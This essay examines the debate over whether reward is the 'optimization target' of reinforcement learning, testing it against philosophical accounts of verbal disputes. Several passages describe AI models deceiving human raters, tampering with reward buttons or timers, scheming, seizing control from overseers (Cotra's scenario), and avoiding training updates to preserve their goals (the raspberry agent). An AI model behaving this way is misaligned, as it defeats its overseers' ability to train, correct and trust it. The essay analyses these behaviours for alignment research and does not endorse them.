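Some writers have tried to keep goal language by specifying whose goal reward is. The 2023 forum post *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* says it is the goal of the people who design the algorithms. They want to build systems that score highly within limits on computing power and training data, using methods that work across many tasks. The post's author accepted Turner's claims but preferred the narrower claim that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily give a system that acts to maximize the reward function. The author found this version more obvious than Turner's and less interesting.

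Researchers literally have goals, so this use of the word needs no translation. But knowing their goals isn't enough to tell what the trained system will do. The author went on to guess that if Dreamer, a general and powerful reinforcement learning method, were used to train a policy to find cheese in a maze, the policy would look more like a reward maximizer than one that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained, because Dreamer's developers had tried harder to build something that produces maximizers. This may be right, but it is based on what the developers wanted, and only tests on the network could confirm it.

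The comments contain a disagreement of the same kind. One participant with experience in computer security thought that a roughly human-level agent could very probably cheat at current training processes. Another wasn't surprised that cheating would be possible, but would have been surprised if the system actually cheated without the method being practically laid out in front of it, because "it's not trying to maximize the reward". They disagreed only about whether the system would use the opportunity, which depends on the policy's target. In the next sentence, the second commenter described "it" as doing gradient descent, which is the algorithm's job, and so used one pronoun for both the policy and the algorithm even while insisting on the distinction.

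Another forum writer distinguished *target states*, the states of the world that an agent's actions aim at, from *success metrics*, the quantities the agent uses to represent how valuable a state is. For example, eating an ice cream is a target state, and the value that a biological reward signal conveys when someone eats it is a success metric. This writer agreed with Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such, but thought reward was still an optimization target in the sense of a success metric.

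The main argument for this concerns agents that never stop learning, which have to choose between pursuing what they currently value and exploring in case something else is more rewarding. The writer argued that such agents must use reward to weigh the two, so reward must do more than reinforce past behavior. The writer also cited neuroscientific evidence that animals compare options on a common scale of value.

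That may be a fair description of animals and some artificial agents. It does not fit the trash robot, whose policy uses no quantity that represents value. The robot explores because it chooses actions at random according to their probabilities, without weighing options. The reward function's output is a success metric for the training algorithm, which is outside the network. The new terms therefore leave Ngo's question open, because we still have to specify whether the algorithm or the policy is using the metric.

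### One phrase with several long versions

In a 2025 essay, Turner argued that cheating by recent language models did not show that reward was their target. One commenter replied that they say things like "RL makes the AI want to get reward" all the time, meaning that the AI does things that would make the reward function give a higher value if nobody had tampered with it. The commenter doubted that anyone expects an AI to care about literal reward, just as nobody expects evolution to have produced people who want to spend their days copying their own DNA in test tubes.

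The same commenter then conceded that some people might expect it after all. The commenter remembered Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as relying heavily on the idea, and thought some people today may be confused in a way they wouldn't be if everyone talked about reward as Turner wants. The commenter was willing to change their own wording if someone could offer an alternative that felt natural and wasn't much longer.

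Someone who replied in the same thread thought it "pretty plausible" that AIs would care about literal reward, and argued that many people would wirehead if they could do it reliably. This person was not necessarily confused, and may simply have held the view that the commenter assumed nobody held. The commenter therefore could not rely on every reader to dismiss the literal meaning of "the AI wants reward".

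Defenders of the shorthand also usually expand it differently, to "training raises expected reward", which describes the algorithm. The commenter's long version, "the AI does things that would make the untampered reward function give a higher value", describes the AI and could be false of a particular system. It isn't perfectly precise, though. Another participant brought up an AI that was told to speed up a computation and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This was tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, but not if it is an input, like a camera, and it is unclear which it is. A reply favoured calling it an input but conceded that there are probably borderline cases.

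"Wants reward" can mean even more things when a system does care about its score. In a story in the 2023 post, aliens train a human captive to predict alien text. Whenever the captive gets a prediction wrong, the aliens operate on the captive's brain to make the right answer more likely next time. The captive notices a card with the answers and copies them. The captive doesn't value a high score, but pursues one because it ends the surgery. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly distinguishes fitness-seekers (including reward-seekers), whose goal is to do well in training, from schemers, which do well in training only because this serves some long-term goal of their own. Someone could say that either kind of system "wants reward", but the two might behave very differently once training no longer affected them.

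Ngo and Turner ran into this problem in their own exchange. Turner had written that reward does not "magically" produce thoughts about reward and reinforce them. Ngo answered that a sufficiently intelligent policy will think about reward anyway, because it will understand machine learning and its own situation. Turner agreed, said he had meant the two halves of his sentence to be read together, and changed "magically" to "automatically". Ngo suggested saying instead that reward does not automatically turn such thoughts into terminal values (things wanted for their own sake). He added that the line between terminal and instrumental values is blurry in humans. He thought that if everyone agrees reward is likely to become a strong instrumental value, that is some reason to expect it could become a terminal one too.

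The defenders are right that competent speakers can expand the shorthand into a longer sentence, but different speakers expand it differently. Järviniemi complained in his review that maximizing reward doesn't even seem to be a well-defined notion, and said that other people's habit of taking it for granted had left him confused or frustrated.

Turner nearly made the same mistake. As language models became known for "reward hacking", he drafted a post conceding that some of his 2022 predictions had been wrong. He abandoned it when he remembered that his essay was about systems that pursue the reward signal itself, not systems that find unintended ways to satisfy a task. He blamed the word "reward" for the confusion. Turner lost track of a distinction he had argued for strongly, so being able to explain the shorthand when asked does little to protect a speaker from being misled by it.

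### What Ringer thought the shorthand hid

Sam Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, rewrote part of Turner's essay in language he found clearer. He began with a common account of how AI systems might become deceptive under reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this account, a model acts, and a human gives it reward if they approve. Humans can be fooled into approving of things they would reject if they knew more, so the model will become deceptive to get more reward. Ringer thought anyone who uses this account is either abbreviating something else or misunderstands reinforcement learning. He believed most alignment researchers were abbreviating, but said he himself had misunderstood.

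Ringer traced his mistake to the way he would have explained the subject to his parents. A dog gets a biscuit for sitting, it likes biscuits, and so it learns to sit. But the dog liked biscuits before the training began. Turner, who posts on the forum as TurnTrout, later made the same complaint about a comparison between reward hacking and people who already want money. He argued that an AI doesn't start out wanting reward and is only updated by it. Ringer asked readers to imagine training from the model's side, pretending that it is conscious. It wakes with no memories, takes some actions and falls unconscious. It then wakes again, slightly altered, and never receives anything. He suggested instead picturing someone who asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the rest.

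This changed how Ringer understood an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent in a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent went to the right-hand end anyway. Ringer first thought that the agent had wanted the coin during training and then switched to wanting the right-hand side. Once he thought of reward as selecting behaviour, there was no switch to explain. Moving toward the coin and always moving right had earned the same reward, so training could have produced either behaviour.

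He then divided the deception story into two versions. In the first, people mistakenly approve of bad behaviour and training makes that behaviour more common, which can happen without the model having a goal. In the second, training produces a model that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with human approval and deceives people to achieve it. This version requires training to produce a model with goals, which might not happen. Ringer had previously been certain that a model would act to get a good score, but now thought only that it could. Deception remained possible in both versions, but the shorthand had obscured the extra step that the second one needs.

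Ringer's replacement is itself a shorthand. A commenter on his post warned against thinking of training as just picking a model with low error from the space of possible models. Gradient descent makes a long series of small changes to one network, rather than breeding from a hundred dogs, and the result depends on where the network started and what each change did. Turner had criticized *Risks from Learned Optimization* for relying on selection in much the same way. The breeding story corrects the idea that a model receives a treat, but readers who take it literally may miss what Turner most wanted them to look at.

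### Expanding one sentence

The difference between the long versions matters most when someone draws a conclusion. Suppose someone says of the trained trash robot that "the model wants reward". As a claim about training, this means that the algorithm repeatedly changed the network in the direction that would raise expected reward in its training situations. As a claim about the deployed system, it means that the network now predicts how much reward each available action will bring and chooses the action with the highest prediction.

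The designers then install the robot in an office where, for the first time, it can reach the button that assigns reward. Pressing the button would give a reward of 10, and putting trash in the bin still gives 1. The person concludes that the robot will press the button.

If the claim about the deployed system is true, the conclusion follows, as long as the robot knows what the button does and can press it. The robot compares a reward of 10 with a reward of 1 and presses. The claim about training does not support the conclusion. Suppose two robots were trained in the same way until each put the trash in the bin 99 times out of 100, for an average reward of 0.99. One learned to recognize trash and carry it to the bin, and makes no predictions about reward. The other learned to predict reward and choose the most rewarding action. The claim about training is true of both, but only the robot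 that predicts reward has a reason to press the button, while the other would carry on clearing up trash.

The claim about training does support other conclusions. Suppose the reward function also gives 1 when the robot hides trash by sweeping it under a rug, and the robot sometimes does this during training. The algorithm will tend to make hiding trash more common than actions that earn nothing, whatever the robot wants. An engineer who predicts that "the robot will learn to hide trash because it wants reward" has reached the right conclusion. The long version adds that the conclusion holds only if the robot tries hiding trash during training.

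Ringer made the opposite mistake. He wrote that any goal a model learns will obviously be something other than getting more reward, because the model never sees the reward. He was right that the reward is usually not an input to the network, but a network can represent things it never receives as inputs. A language model that has read about reward functions might work out how one is scoring it and act on that knowledge. So we can't tell from how the algorithm uses reward whether the network seeks it.

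### When the short form is safe

"The agent maximizes reward" is safe shorthand when the conclusion is about the training process, such as a comparison of two algorithms, or about how well a system will score in situations like those it trained on. Järviniemi, who criticized careless talk about maximizing, still thought "trained models get high reward" was a good first approximation. Saying that the agent maximizes reward becomes risky when someone uses it to predict what a system will do in a new kind of situation, especially if the system could get reward without doing the task. In those cases, the claims it could stand for lead to different predictions, so an argument that starts with one claim and ends with another doesn't establish its conclusion.

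Whether the shorthand is harmless also depends on the audience. Engineers who share a training set-up will probably expand it in the same way. Readers of an essay about the dangers of advanced AI may not, because some of them think a capable system really would pursue reward and others think the idea is absurd. Like someone writing about a selfish elephant, writers addressing these readers have to say which sense they mean whenever it affects the argument.

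This doesn't have to take many words. Ngo's terms add only "the algorithm's" or "the policy's". The commenter who wanted a natural replacement for "RL makes the AI want to get reward" could write "RL teaches the AI to do what scores well", which is one word longer.

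## The reply that the new terms change no predictions

Chris van Merwijk made the third reply to Turner by comparing two statements. Both say that a reward function affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations the model already performs, and that it does not encode the model's own goal. They differ only in whether they call the reward function an objective function. Van Merwijk asked what difference in meaning this made. He thought that once someone accepts the part about reinforcement, saying that reward is not an objective implies nothing further about how a deep reinforcement learner works and only adds "a high-level conceptual story".

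People who defend goal language as shorthand think the old words are good enough. Van Merwijk's question is more radical, because if the two sentences imply the same behaviour in every case, no experiment could support one over the other. He was not sure of the answer, and allowed that he might be missing a real difference, or that the word "objective" might be misleading his intuitions even though he had the mechanism right. His two reasons for keeping the word were that we can think of the learning algorithm as having an objective and making imperfect choices, and that we can think of the reward function as encoding a task people have in mind. Turner asked why this was reasonable.

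In a much later and firmer reply, van Merwijk wrote that a criterion for reinforcing computations fits his definition of an objective. He concluded that when Turner says reward is not a kind of objective, Turner is making a claim about an ill-defined word and "not a claim about math/the world".

Both sentences contain the idea about existing computations that Turner withdrew as a general description in November 2022. We can easily repair them by saying instead that reward affects behaviour only by setting the size and direction of the changes to the network. Someone who accepts either repaired sentence will calculate that the trash robot's first reward raises the probability of binning trash from 0.50 to 0.73, without assuming anything about whether the robot now cares about reward.

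### The blue cake

Turner answered that he wouldn't call reward an objective unless an agent had learned to value reinforcement for its own sake. He guessed that using the word in other cases was like saying "My cake is red" when the cake is blue.

The comparison assumes that the terms have an agreed meaning, which van Merwijk disputes. Everyone agrees on what "red" means, so a person who orders a red cake and opens the box learns something about the cake. Van Merwijk and Turner, by contrast, already agreed on the facts. In the technical sense of "objective", the expected return in the policy gradient formula is an objective, regardless of what the trained network optimizes for.

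But van Merwijk's sentence is slightly imprecise even in that sense, because the reward function is only one of the things that determine expected return. It would be more accurate to say that the reward function helps define the objective. This correction doesn't help Turner much, because it doesn't change any predictions either.

Turner also said that the word is "just not how to communicate the concept". This is a better argument than the cake argument, but it concerns readers' beliefs, which can differ even when two descriptions imply the same predictions about every machine. Van Merwijk had already conceded that "objective" may fail to convey the mechanism in practice.

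### Reward and utility as different types

Turner gave a more technical answer to another commenter, who argued that two imaginary researchers, Bob and Carol, were only pursuing different strategies in different terms. Bob wanted several things to be equal, including the agent's behaviour, a utility function and the reward function. Turner replied that he either didn't understand the equals sign or disagreed. He said that a behaviour, a utility function, an abstract reward function and the reinforcement events that occur in training are different types of object, so Bob's strategy was incoherent. Programmers use "type" in this sense when they say that a number cannot equal a list of names.

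Turner is right that a reinforcement event, such as the robot's training algorithm processing a reward of 1, is not a ranking of outcomes. He is also right that behaviour isn't a function that scores behaviour. His argument for distinguishing reward functions from utility functions is much weaker, because both can assign numbers to the same things. A table that gives 1 to trash in the bin and 0 to trash on the floor could be either. It is a reward function when a training algorithm uses it to compute updates, and a utility function when someone uses it to compare outcomes. Bob could repair his strategy by saying that he wants the reward function to rank outcomes in the same order as the utility function, which is a coherent wish even if it is a bad plan.

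The difference in use can still matter. Suppose the designers of the trash robot again add 4 to every reward, so that binning trash earns 5 and leaving it earns 4, but this time subtract no baseline. The new table is equivalent to the old one as a utility function, since binning is still better by 1. But if the robot leaves the trash on its first try, the reward of 4 moves the logits to 2 and −2, and the probability of leaving the trash jumps from 0.50 to 0.98. The added constant averages out of the gradient over many runs sampled from the same starting policy, but after this first update the robot will rarely try the bin.

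A designer who checked only whether the table ranked outcomes correctly would miss this, and Turner warns against this kind of mistake in his classificatory claim. Accepting either of van Merwijk's sentences would be enough to avoid it, because the calculation comes from the part they share. The type argument is therefore a reason for people who think of reward only as a ranking to learn the mechanism. It doesn't show that someone who already knows the mechanism makes any mistake by using the word "objective".

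### What Turner conceded

Turner came close to accepting this in his reply to van Merwijk. He still thought that *Risks from Learned Optimization* was not what he would have written if he had absorbed the lessons of his own essay, but he allowed that this was possibly "a terminological/framing thing". Van Merwijk's comment had moved him somewhat, though he mostly kept his view.

He then fell back on his complaint that people who understand the mechanism in practice don't use it when they theorize, for instance about "selecting for high-reward models". If the old vocabulary causes this, that is a reason to change it. But this is a hypothesis about researchers, and testing it would require studying how they reason.

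Van Merwijk used the old vocabulary, calling reward the base objective, and it had not misled him about wireheading. When he corrected people on the subject, he told them not to expect wireheading in the generic case unless the option is present in the training environment, "for basically these reasons". Turner says nearly the same about an agent that never tries the button during training.

### Ngo's request for a specific disagreement

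If the reframing changes predictions, Turner should have been able to name an existing prediction that it changes. Richard Ngo asked him to do this for Ajeya Cotra's 2022 threat model. In Cotra's scenario, a company trains a powerful system with human feedback on many kinds of task. The system learns to do whatever earns high ratings, including misleading its raters, and eventually takes control from them.

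Turner said he had considered searching Cotra's post for disagreements but held back, partly because he thought people would become defensive if he simply told them how he believed their reasoning was wrong. He admitted that this left the essay ambiguous about whether, and why, he thought others were mistaken.

Tact is an understandable motive, but a list of disagreements with Cotra would have been the most direct answer to the deflationary reply. Without one, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that there were no disagreements to list. Rohin Shah's comment gives some reason to doubt this. He wrote that he disagreed somewhat with Cotra's post for reasons similar to Turner's. So Shah thought the essay's reasoning bore on an actual forecast, and he could use it there without adopting the new vocabulary.

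### Does gradient descent converge?

Another commenter, asked for an argument that reward is the optimization target, objected to the question. They compared asking whether reward is "the" target to asking "does SGD converge?" SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train a neural network by many small corrections, and it converges if those corrections settle down. The commenter thought the answer to either question depends on several factors and often isn't best treated as yes or no.

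A simpler case, without the randomness, shows what the comparison implies. Suppose an algorithm minimizes x² by repeatedly subtracting the slope, 2x, multiplied by a step size. Starting from x = 1 with a step size of 0.1, x moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and approaches zero. With a step size of 1, x jumps between −1 and 1 forever. With a step size of 1.1, x moves to −1.2, then 1.44, and gets further from zero each time. The question "Does gradient descent converge?" has a definite answer only once someone specifies the function and the step size.

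This objection differs from van Merwijk's, though both make the argument over the title look misguided. Van Merwijk thought that nothing was left to find out once the mechanism was given, while the commenter thought there was still a good deal to learn by examining each set-up separately. The commenter's example was an agent that plans by optimizing a reward function, for which it seemed appropriate to say that reward is the target.

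Someone replied to that example that a planning agent often judges imagined futures with a learned *value function*, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, rather than with the true reward function. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go, mostly works this way, because the games it imagines usually stop before anyone has won. If the value estimates become perfect, maximizing them is as good as maximizing reward. The same person doubted that they would become perfect for a general agent in the real world, because it has far too many possible actions to try them all and can't undo some of them.

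Turner draws the line in a similar place. He has said that a system that searches exhaustively through possible futures and scores them with the actual reward does optimize reward, but that AlphaZero as a whole doesn't. He also said the lesson of his essay applies beyond the model-free methods he analyzed there. His classification of AlphaZero can be disputed, but that dispute is about which number a planner compares when it chooses, and an engineer can check this in the code.

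### Steiner's buttons

Charlie Steiner, another forum contributor, proposed a case in which these details would make a visible difference. He suggested to Turner that the same reward signal could either update a whole network directly or train a reward predictor inside a planning agent, and that the planning agent would act much more like a maximizer. Turner replied that his arguments applied to the planner too, and Steiner thought there might be something to bet on.

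He imagined a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares, in which the agent can see everything. An easy task is near its starting point. Later in each run, an automated system in another part of the grid sets a pattern of buttons, and the pattern at the end of the run determines the reward. In 99% of runs, the system chooses a pattern that matches how well the agent did the task. In the other 1%, the reward is random. The agent can walk over and change the buttons, but the rule that turns patterns into rewards is too complicated for the agent to work out quickly.

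Steiner gave no reward values, so suppose that success at the task gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0. In a mild version, half of the button patterns give 1 and half give 0. An agent that always does the task averages 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.995. An agent that always leaves the buttons in a good pattern gets 1, so mastering the buttons adds 0.005. In a harsh version, a tenth of the patterns give 1, a tenth give 0 and the rest give −10. A random pattern then averages −7.9, and an agent that always does the task averages 0.99 − 0.079, or 0.911. Mastering the buttons now adds 0.089, nearly eighteen times as much as in the mild version.

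Steiner predicted that if random presses usually bring a very bad reward, an agent trained by plain gradient descent will learn the task and, with very high probability, never learn to manipulate the buttons. In the harsh version, the agent's early, clumsy presses earn an average reward of −7.9, so training discourages pressing long before the agent could learn a good pattern. Someone who predicted behaviour only from how much reward was available would instead expect more interference with the buttons in the harsh version.

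If random presses are fairly neutral, he expected a sizeable fraction of such agents to play with the buttons instead of doing the task, and to slowly learn good patterns from there. The mild version shows why, since a beginner that completes the task in one run out of ten averages about 0.10 by trying the task and 0.50 by pressing buttons at random.

Steiner expected other algorithms to behave differently. He thought a sizeable fraction of model-based agents such as EfficientZero would learn to manipulate the buttons even when mistakes were heavily penalized. The fraction might depend on how thoroughly the agent had learned the easy task and how different the two courses of action were. He expected Agent57, a DeepMind system built to explore games in which rewards are hard to find, to be much more successful still, because it would investigate the buttons, build a model of them and collect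 the last 1% of the reward.

Turner answered that these all sounded "somewhat like predictions I would make". He had meant the narrower claim that if the button is out of easy reach and the agent doesn't come across it early in training, then once the agent is capable enough to understand the button, it won't want to rush over and press it.

This exchange is good evidence for the reply that the new terms change no predictions. Steiner and Turner seemed to disagree about whether a planning agent acts like a reward maximizer. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Steiner replaced the general statement with a specific case, made up of a grid, some buttons and a list of algorithms. His predictions don't depend on whether anyone calls the reward function an objective.

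Steiner and Turner still disagreed about Agent57. Steiner thought that it, or a successor, would press even a distant button once it had figured out how. He suspected that the design changes that let a system beat *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very sparse rewards, are much like those that would make it act as though reward motivated it in a wider range of situations. Turner had not looked into Agent57, but expected it not to optimize reward in the cases his essay was about. They disagreed about what a particular kind of system would do, so changing the vocabulary would not settle it.

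### The raspberry and the blueberry

A larger disagreement of this kind remained after Turner's exchange with Jacob Cannell, who also writes about machine learning on the forum. It concerned an agent that had learned in training to seek raspberries, and a maze containing a blueberry that would bring a reward of 100. Turner argued that the agent might deliberately stay out of the maze. If it ate the blueberry, the algorithm would train on that experience and turn it into an agent that seeks blueberries. The future would then contain fewer raspberries, an outcome that an agent seeking raspberries would avoid.

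Some more numbers, which don't come from the exchange, make the calculation easier to follow. Suppose each raspberry brings a reward of 1, and the trip through the maze takes as long as gathering 20 raspberries. If the agent stays out, it will gather 1,000 raspberries over the rest of its existence. If it takes the blueberry, the update will send it back to the maze so often that it gathers only 100. Turner's agent compares 1,000 raspberries with 100 and stays out. It may know that the blueberry brings a reward of 100, but it treats that reward as a measure of how strongly the blueberry would change it, and so as a reason to avoid it.

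Cannell thought this bizarre. He argued that an agent that can predict the effects of its own future updates must already be model-based, and that such an agent will predict more reward from the blueberry and go and get it. EfficientZero is the kind of agent he had in mind. *Remaking EfficientZero (as best I can)* traces its design back through MuZero to AlphaZero and its value function. EfficientZero needed only two hours of play per game to exceed average human scores on a standard set of Atari games. It plans by comparing predicted returns, so in the example it compares 100 from the maze with 20 from the raspberries it could gather in the same time, and enters the maze.

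Cannell is right about that system, provided that its model predicts the reward of 100. If it has never encountered a blueberry or anything similar, it may not predict that reward. He is also right that Turner's agent has to predict reward, since the size of the update depends on that prediction. But his conclusion doesn't follow from this alone, because an agent can predict a quantity without choosing its actions by it. A person can predict how pleasant a drug would be and refuse it for that reason. EfficientZero's designers built it to choose actions by predicted return, but a policy network need not choose that way. One trained by policy gradients could, in principle, learn to predict rewards and still rank plans by raspberries.

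Turner's story also has demanding conditions. The agent has to understand its training before the training changes its goal, and it needs control over what it experiences. Turner said that the agent could reduce its probability of exploring the maze to zero if exploration is *on-policy*, meaning the training data come from the agent's own current choices. A method that also learns from other agents' runs could still expose the agent to the blueberry.

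Even with on-policy training, a softmax policy gives every action some probability above zero. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of entering the maze on each run, it has about a 1% chance of entering at least once in 10,000 runs. With the simple update rule and the learning rate of 1 from the trash example, a reward of 100 from a single visit would raise the logit for entering the maze by about 100 and lower the logit for staying out by about as much. The agent would then enter almost every time. With a much smaller learning rate, the agent could enter once by accident and still usually stay out afterwards.

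So the raspberry agent is possible but fragile, and Cannell's planner is a realistic description of some systems and not of others. Observation could still settle Turner and Cannell's disagreement. Turner expects that an agent that knows about the blueberry may stay out of the maze, and Cannell expects it to go in. They can describe the update in the same way and agree that eating the blueberry would make the agent more likely to seek blueberries. Their predictions differ because they disagree about what the agent uses to compare its plans.

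### Which claim the reply reaches

Van Merwijk's sentences leave that question open. According to both, the reward function doesn't encode the model's goal, but this only rules out the idea that training copies the function into the model. A model could still come to pursue reward because the updates happened to produce that motive. Someone could therefore accept either sentence and side with either Cannell or Turner about the blueberry.

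The reply therefore applies to Turner's classificatory claim, that reward is the wrong kind of thing to be a utility function or an objective. For readers who already accept the mechanism, it succeeds, because neither the cake example nor the argument about types changes their predictions. It doesn't apply to the empirical claim that trained agents will not come to value reward intrinsically and primarily. If Turner gave up the classificatory claim and called reward an objective, he and Cannell would still disagree about whether the agent goes into the maze.

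## Tests for whether a dispute is only about words

Van Merwijk decided that he and Turner were arguing about an ill-defined word, whereas Turner and Cannell seemed to be arguing about what an agent would do. Philosophers often have to judge whether their own arguments are only about words, and some have tried to explain how to tell.

The usual example of a dispute that is only about words comes from William James. A man walks around a tree, and a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk always stays between them. Onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that the man does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but doesn't if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once the onlookers distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

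David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when the parties disagree about the sentence only because they disagree about what some word in it means. On this definition, whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is arguing. Onlookers who agree about how the man and the squirrel moved are arguing only about words when they dispute the sentence "The man goes round the squirrel". If some of them thought the animal was a mouse, they could dispute the same sentence because they disagreed about the animal.

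### Banning the word

Chalmers's main method is elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and its accepted synonyms, then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. If they find one that was part of the original dispute, they were arguing about more than the word. If they can't, the dispute was wholly verbal, except in the case of a few very basic words.

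People who argue over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used a knife on his ex-wife. But people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may find, once they stop using the word "planet", that they agree about everything Pluto is and does. They might still disagree about whether astronomers should use their terms in the way most useful to science. Chalmers doesn't count that disagreement as showing that the dispute is about more than words, because settling it would settle the argument about Pluto only by settling what "planet" should mean.

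He also needs a way to exclude unrelated disagreements that two people happen to have at the same time. He suggests that a smaller dispute is part of a larger one if reasonable parties who resolved the smaller one would then agree about the larger one too, whichever way they settled it. If the smaller dispute contains another doubtful word, the parties can ban that word too and repeat the process.

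In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the forum where Turner published, gave readers similar advice in *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*. Turner's proposal to say "cognition-updater" instead of "reward" only partly follows that advice, because it substitutes one name for another, while Yudkowsky and Chalmers wanted people to describe the thing itself. The sentence "the AI will seek to have its cognition updated" also still contains "seek", which is the more troublesome word. Everyone in the dispute can agree that reward is a number used in training, but they disagree about whether a system "seeks" it.

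### Splitting the word

For disputes about what something is, Chalmers recommends a variant he calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They ban the word "freedom" and call these abilities freedom₁ and freedom₂. They may then find that they disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which would be a clearer dispute than their original one, or that they agree about what each ability is worth and what it makes possible.

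In the second case, the philosophers might say they still disagree about which one is *really* freedom. Chalmers replies that this question can only be about how people use a word or which concept they ordinarily have in mind. A linguist or psychologist could investigate it, but the answer would add nothing to what the philosophers know about the two abilities. He thinks it would be "fetishistic" to value that answer for its own sake.

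The gambit works well on the title of Turner's essay. Ngo had already distinguished two senses of "target", the algorithm's target and the policy's, which we can call target₁ and target₂. Which of them should be called the "optimization target" is a question about usage.

Splitting the word can also expose a false agreement. Chalmers notes that people sometimes accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. Järviniemi and Turner could both say "reward is not the optimization target" and seem to agree. But Järviniemi thought that reward-seeking might still be very likely, and Turner did not, so they would still disagree about how trained agents will turn out.

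### Words that have no replacement

The elimination test has an exception, because a dispute may be real even when the parties run out of other words to state it in. A follower of Kant and someone who judges acts by their consequences may disagree about whether an act is right. If they ban "right", they will probably say that people "ought" or "ought not" to do it, and if they ban every moral word, they may be unable to state any disagreement at all. Chalmers thinks they may then have reached *bedrock*, a real dispute over a concept so basic that no more basic terms can clarify it. He treats some disputes about whether mice are conscious in the same way.

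He thinks people can only rarely claim that a word is bedrock. If two people disagree about whether a vehicle is a car but agree on everything else about it, nobody would take "car" to be bedrock. So anyone who wants to exempt a word from the test has to show why it is more like "ought" than "car".

### Interpreting the other side

Eli Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to give up a word. He had met a woman who insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup, and he asks us to imagine a community like ours except that everyone talks as she does. These people see glasses every day, so it is more sensible to conclude that their word "cup" covers glasses than that they keep misjudging what they see. Their sentence "a glass is a cup" is therefore true in their language. Hirsch's sentence "a glass is not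 a cup" is likewise true in the language of people who talk as he does. If each side's sentences are true in its own imagined language, the dispute is verbal.

Most disputes fail this test, often because of what people would say after seeing more evidence. Hirsch describes a friend who believes that a ball thrown into the air hits the ground much faster than it left the hand. A community that agreed with the friend would withdraw the claim after a few experiments. An interpreter who took their original claim to be true would have to treat the withdrawal as a mistake. Hirsch concludes that the community was wrong about how balls move, and that his dispute with his friend is also about how balls move.

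Chalmers thinks Hirsch's test misses some verbal disputes. Suppose two people agree about everything Sue did, including that she said something false while believing it to be true, but disagree about whether she lied. One says she did, because he wrongly thinks any false statement is a lie. He would take this back if he reflected on the word. Hirsch's test seems to count the dispute as substantive, because even in a community of people who make his mistake, he could mean the usual thing by "lie" and still misunderstand the word.

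According to C. S. I. Jenkins's *Merely Verbal Disputes* (2014), two people have a merely verbal dispute if they sincerely appear to disagree, do not disagree about the subject matter, and appear to disagree only because they use some piece of language differently. Arguments about language don't automatically count as merely verbal. People who argue about whether it is acceptable to use "literally" for emphasis do disagree about their subject matter, which is a word.

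J. T. M. Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, complains that Jenkins's definition is only as clear as the idea of a subject matter. In his example, one person in a pub says that Bernie Sanders won "the election" with 79.6% of the vote, and another corrects him to 69.8%. The first was talking about the Alaskan primary and the second about the Hawaiian one, and both figures were right. Jenkins could say that the subject matter had shifted, but Miller thinks we recognize this only because we already know which primary each speaker meant. He proposes looking instead at the speakers' *common ground*, meaning what both accept, and know each other to accept, for the purposes of the conversation. A dispute is merely verbal if each person's claim is already in the common ground and they fail to notice because of how they express it.

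### Three sentences about reward

Three sentences have caused much of the dispute over Turner's essay. The table shows what each side could say about them without using the disputed word or its near-synonyms. Supporters accept each sentence as written, and opponents reject it.

| Sentence | Supporters, without the key word | Opponents, without the key word | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
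| "Reinforcement learning **maximizes** reward" | Updates tend to change the network in a direction that raises expected return | The same | None, unless supporters also mean that training finds the highest reward available |
| "Reward is an **objective**" | Reward affects the size and direction of the changes to the network | The same | Which word to use |
| "The trained agent **pursues** reward" | If it can, the agent will take reward without the task over the task without reward | It will not | What the agent will do |

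Turner accepts that updates push expected return upward. But some people use "maximizes" to mean something stronger, that training ends with the policy that gets the most reward possible. Suppose a button in the trash robot's training room gives a reward of 10, and the robot has a one-in-100,000 chance of pressing it on each run. Over 1,000 runs, the chance that it ever presses the button is about 1%. People who use "maximizes" in these two ways will disagree about what the robot will do, not only about the word. Those who mean only that updates push expected return upward will expect it to end up binning trash for a reward of 1, while those who mean that training finds the maximum will expect it to end up pressing the button.

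Van Merwijk had more or less applied the elimination test to the word "objective" already with his paired sentences, and nobody has produced a replacement sentence about training that he and Turner dispute. Turner did doubt Ngo's view that improving reward functions is among the few practical ways to shape how a system thinks. That is a real disagreement, but it is separate from the dispute about the word, because Turner could be persuaded that better reward functions help a great deal and still refuse to call reward an objective.

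Hirsch's test gives the same verdict and helps explain why Turner thought the word mattered. In a community that talks like van Merwijk, a criterion for reinforcing computations is an objective, so "reward is an objective" is true whatever the trained system turns out to be like. Turner had said that he would use the word only for an agent that had learned to value reinforcement for its own sake. In a community that talks like him, the sentence is a claim about what a particular trained agent values, so it is false of a robot that cares only about trash and would be true of one that had come to value reward.

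The disagreement remains when the parties can't use "pursues", "wants", "seeks" or "values". They can still describe the office where the robot can reach the reward button and say whether they think the robot will press it. We can apply Hirsch's test by imagining a community whose members all say that trained agents pursue reward. They then watch a thousand such robots keep picking up trash, even though each robot understands the button and can reach it. If they would withdraw their claim after seeing this, the claim was about how robots behave and not only about words.

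The commenter vonnik, who said that reward was the target "by definition", might not withdraw that claim. If nothing the robots did could change his mind, then he uses "the agent optimizes for reward" to describe only how the agent was trained, and his dispute with Turner was verbal. If he expected the robots to press the button, the dispute was substantive. We would have to ask him, because, as Chalmers points out, whether a dispute is verbal depends on the parties and not on the sentence alone.

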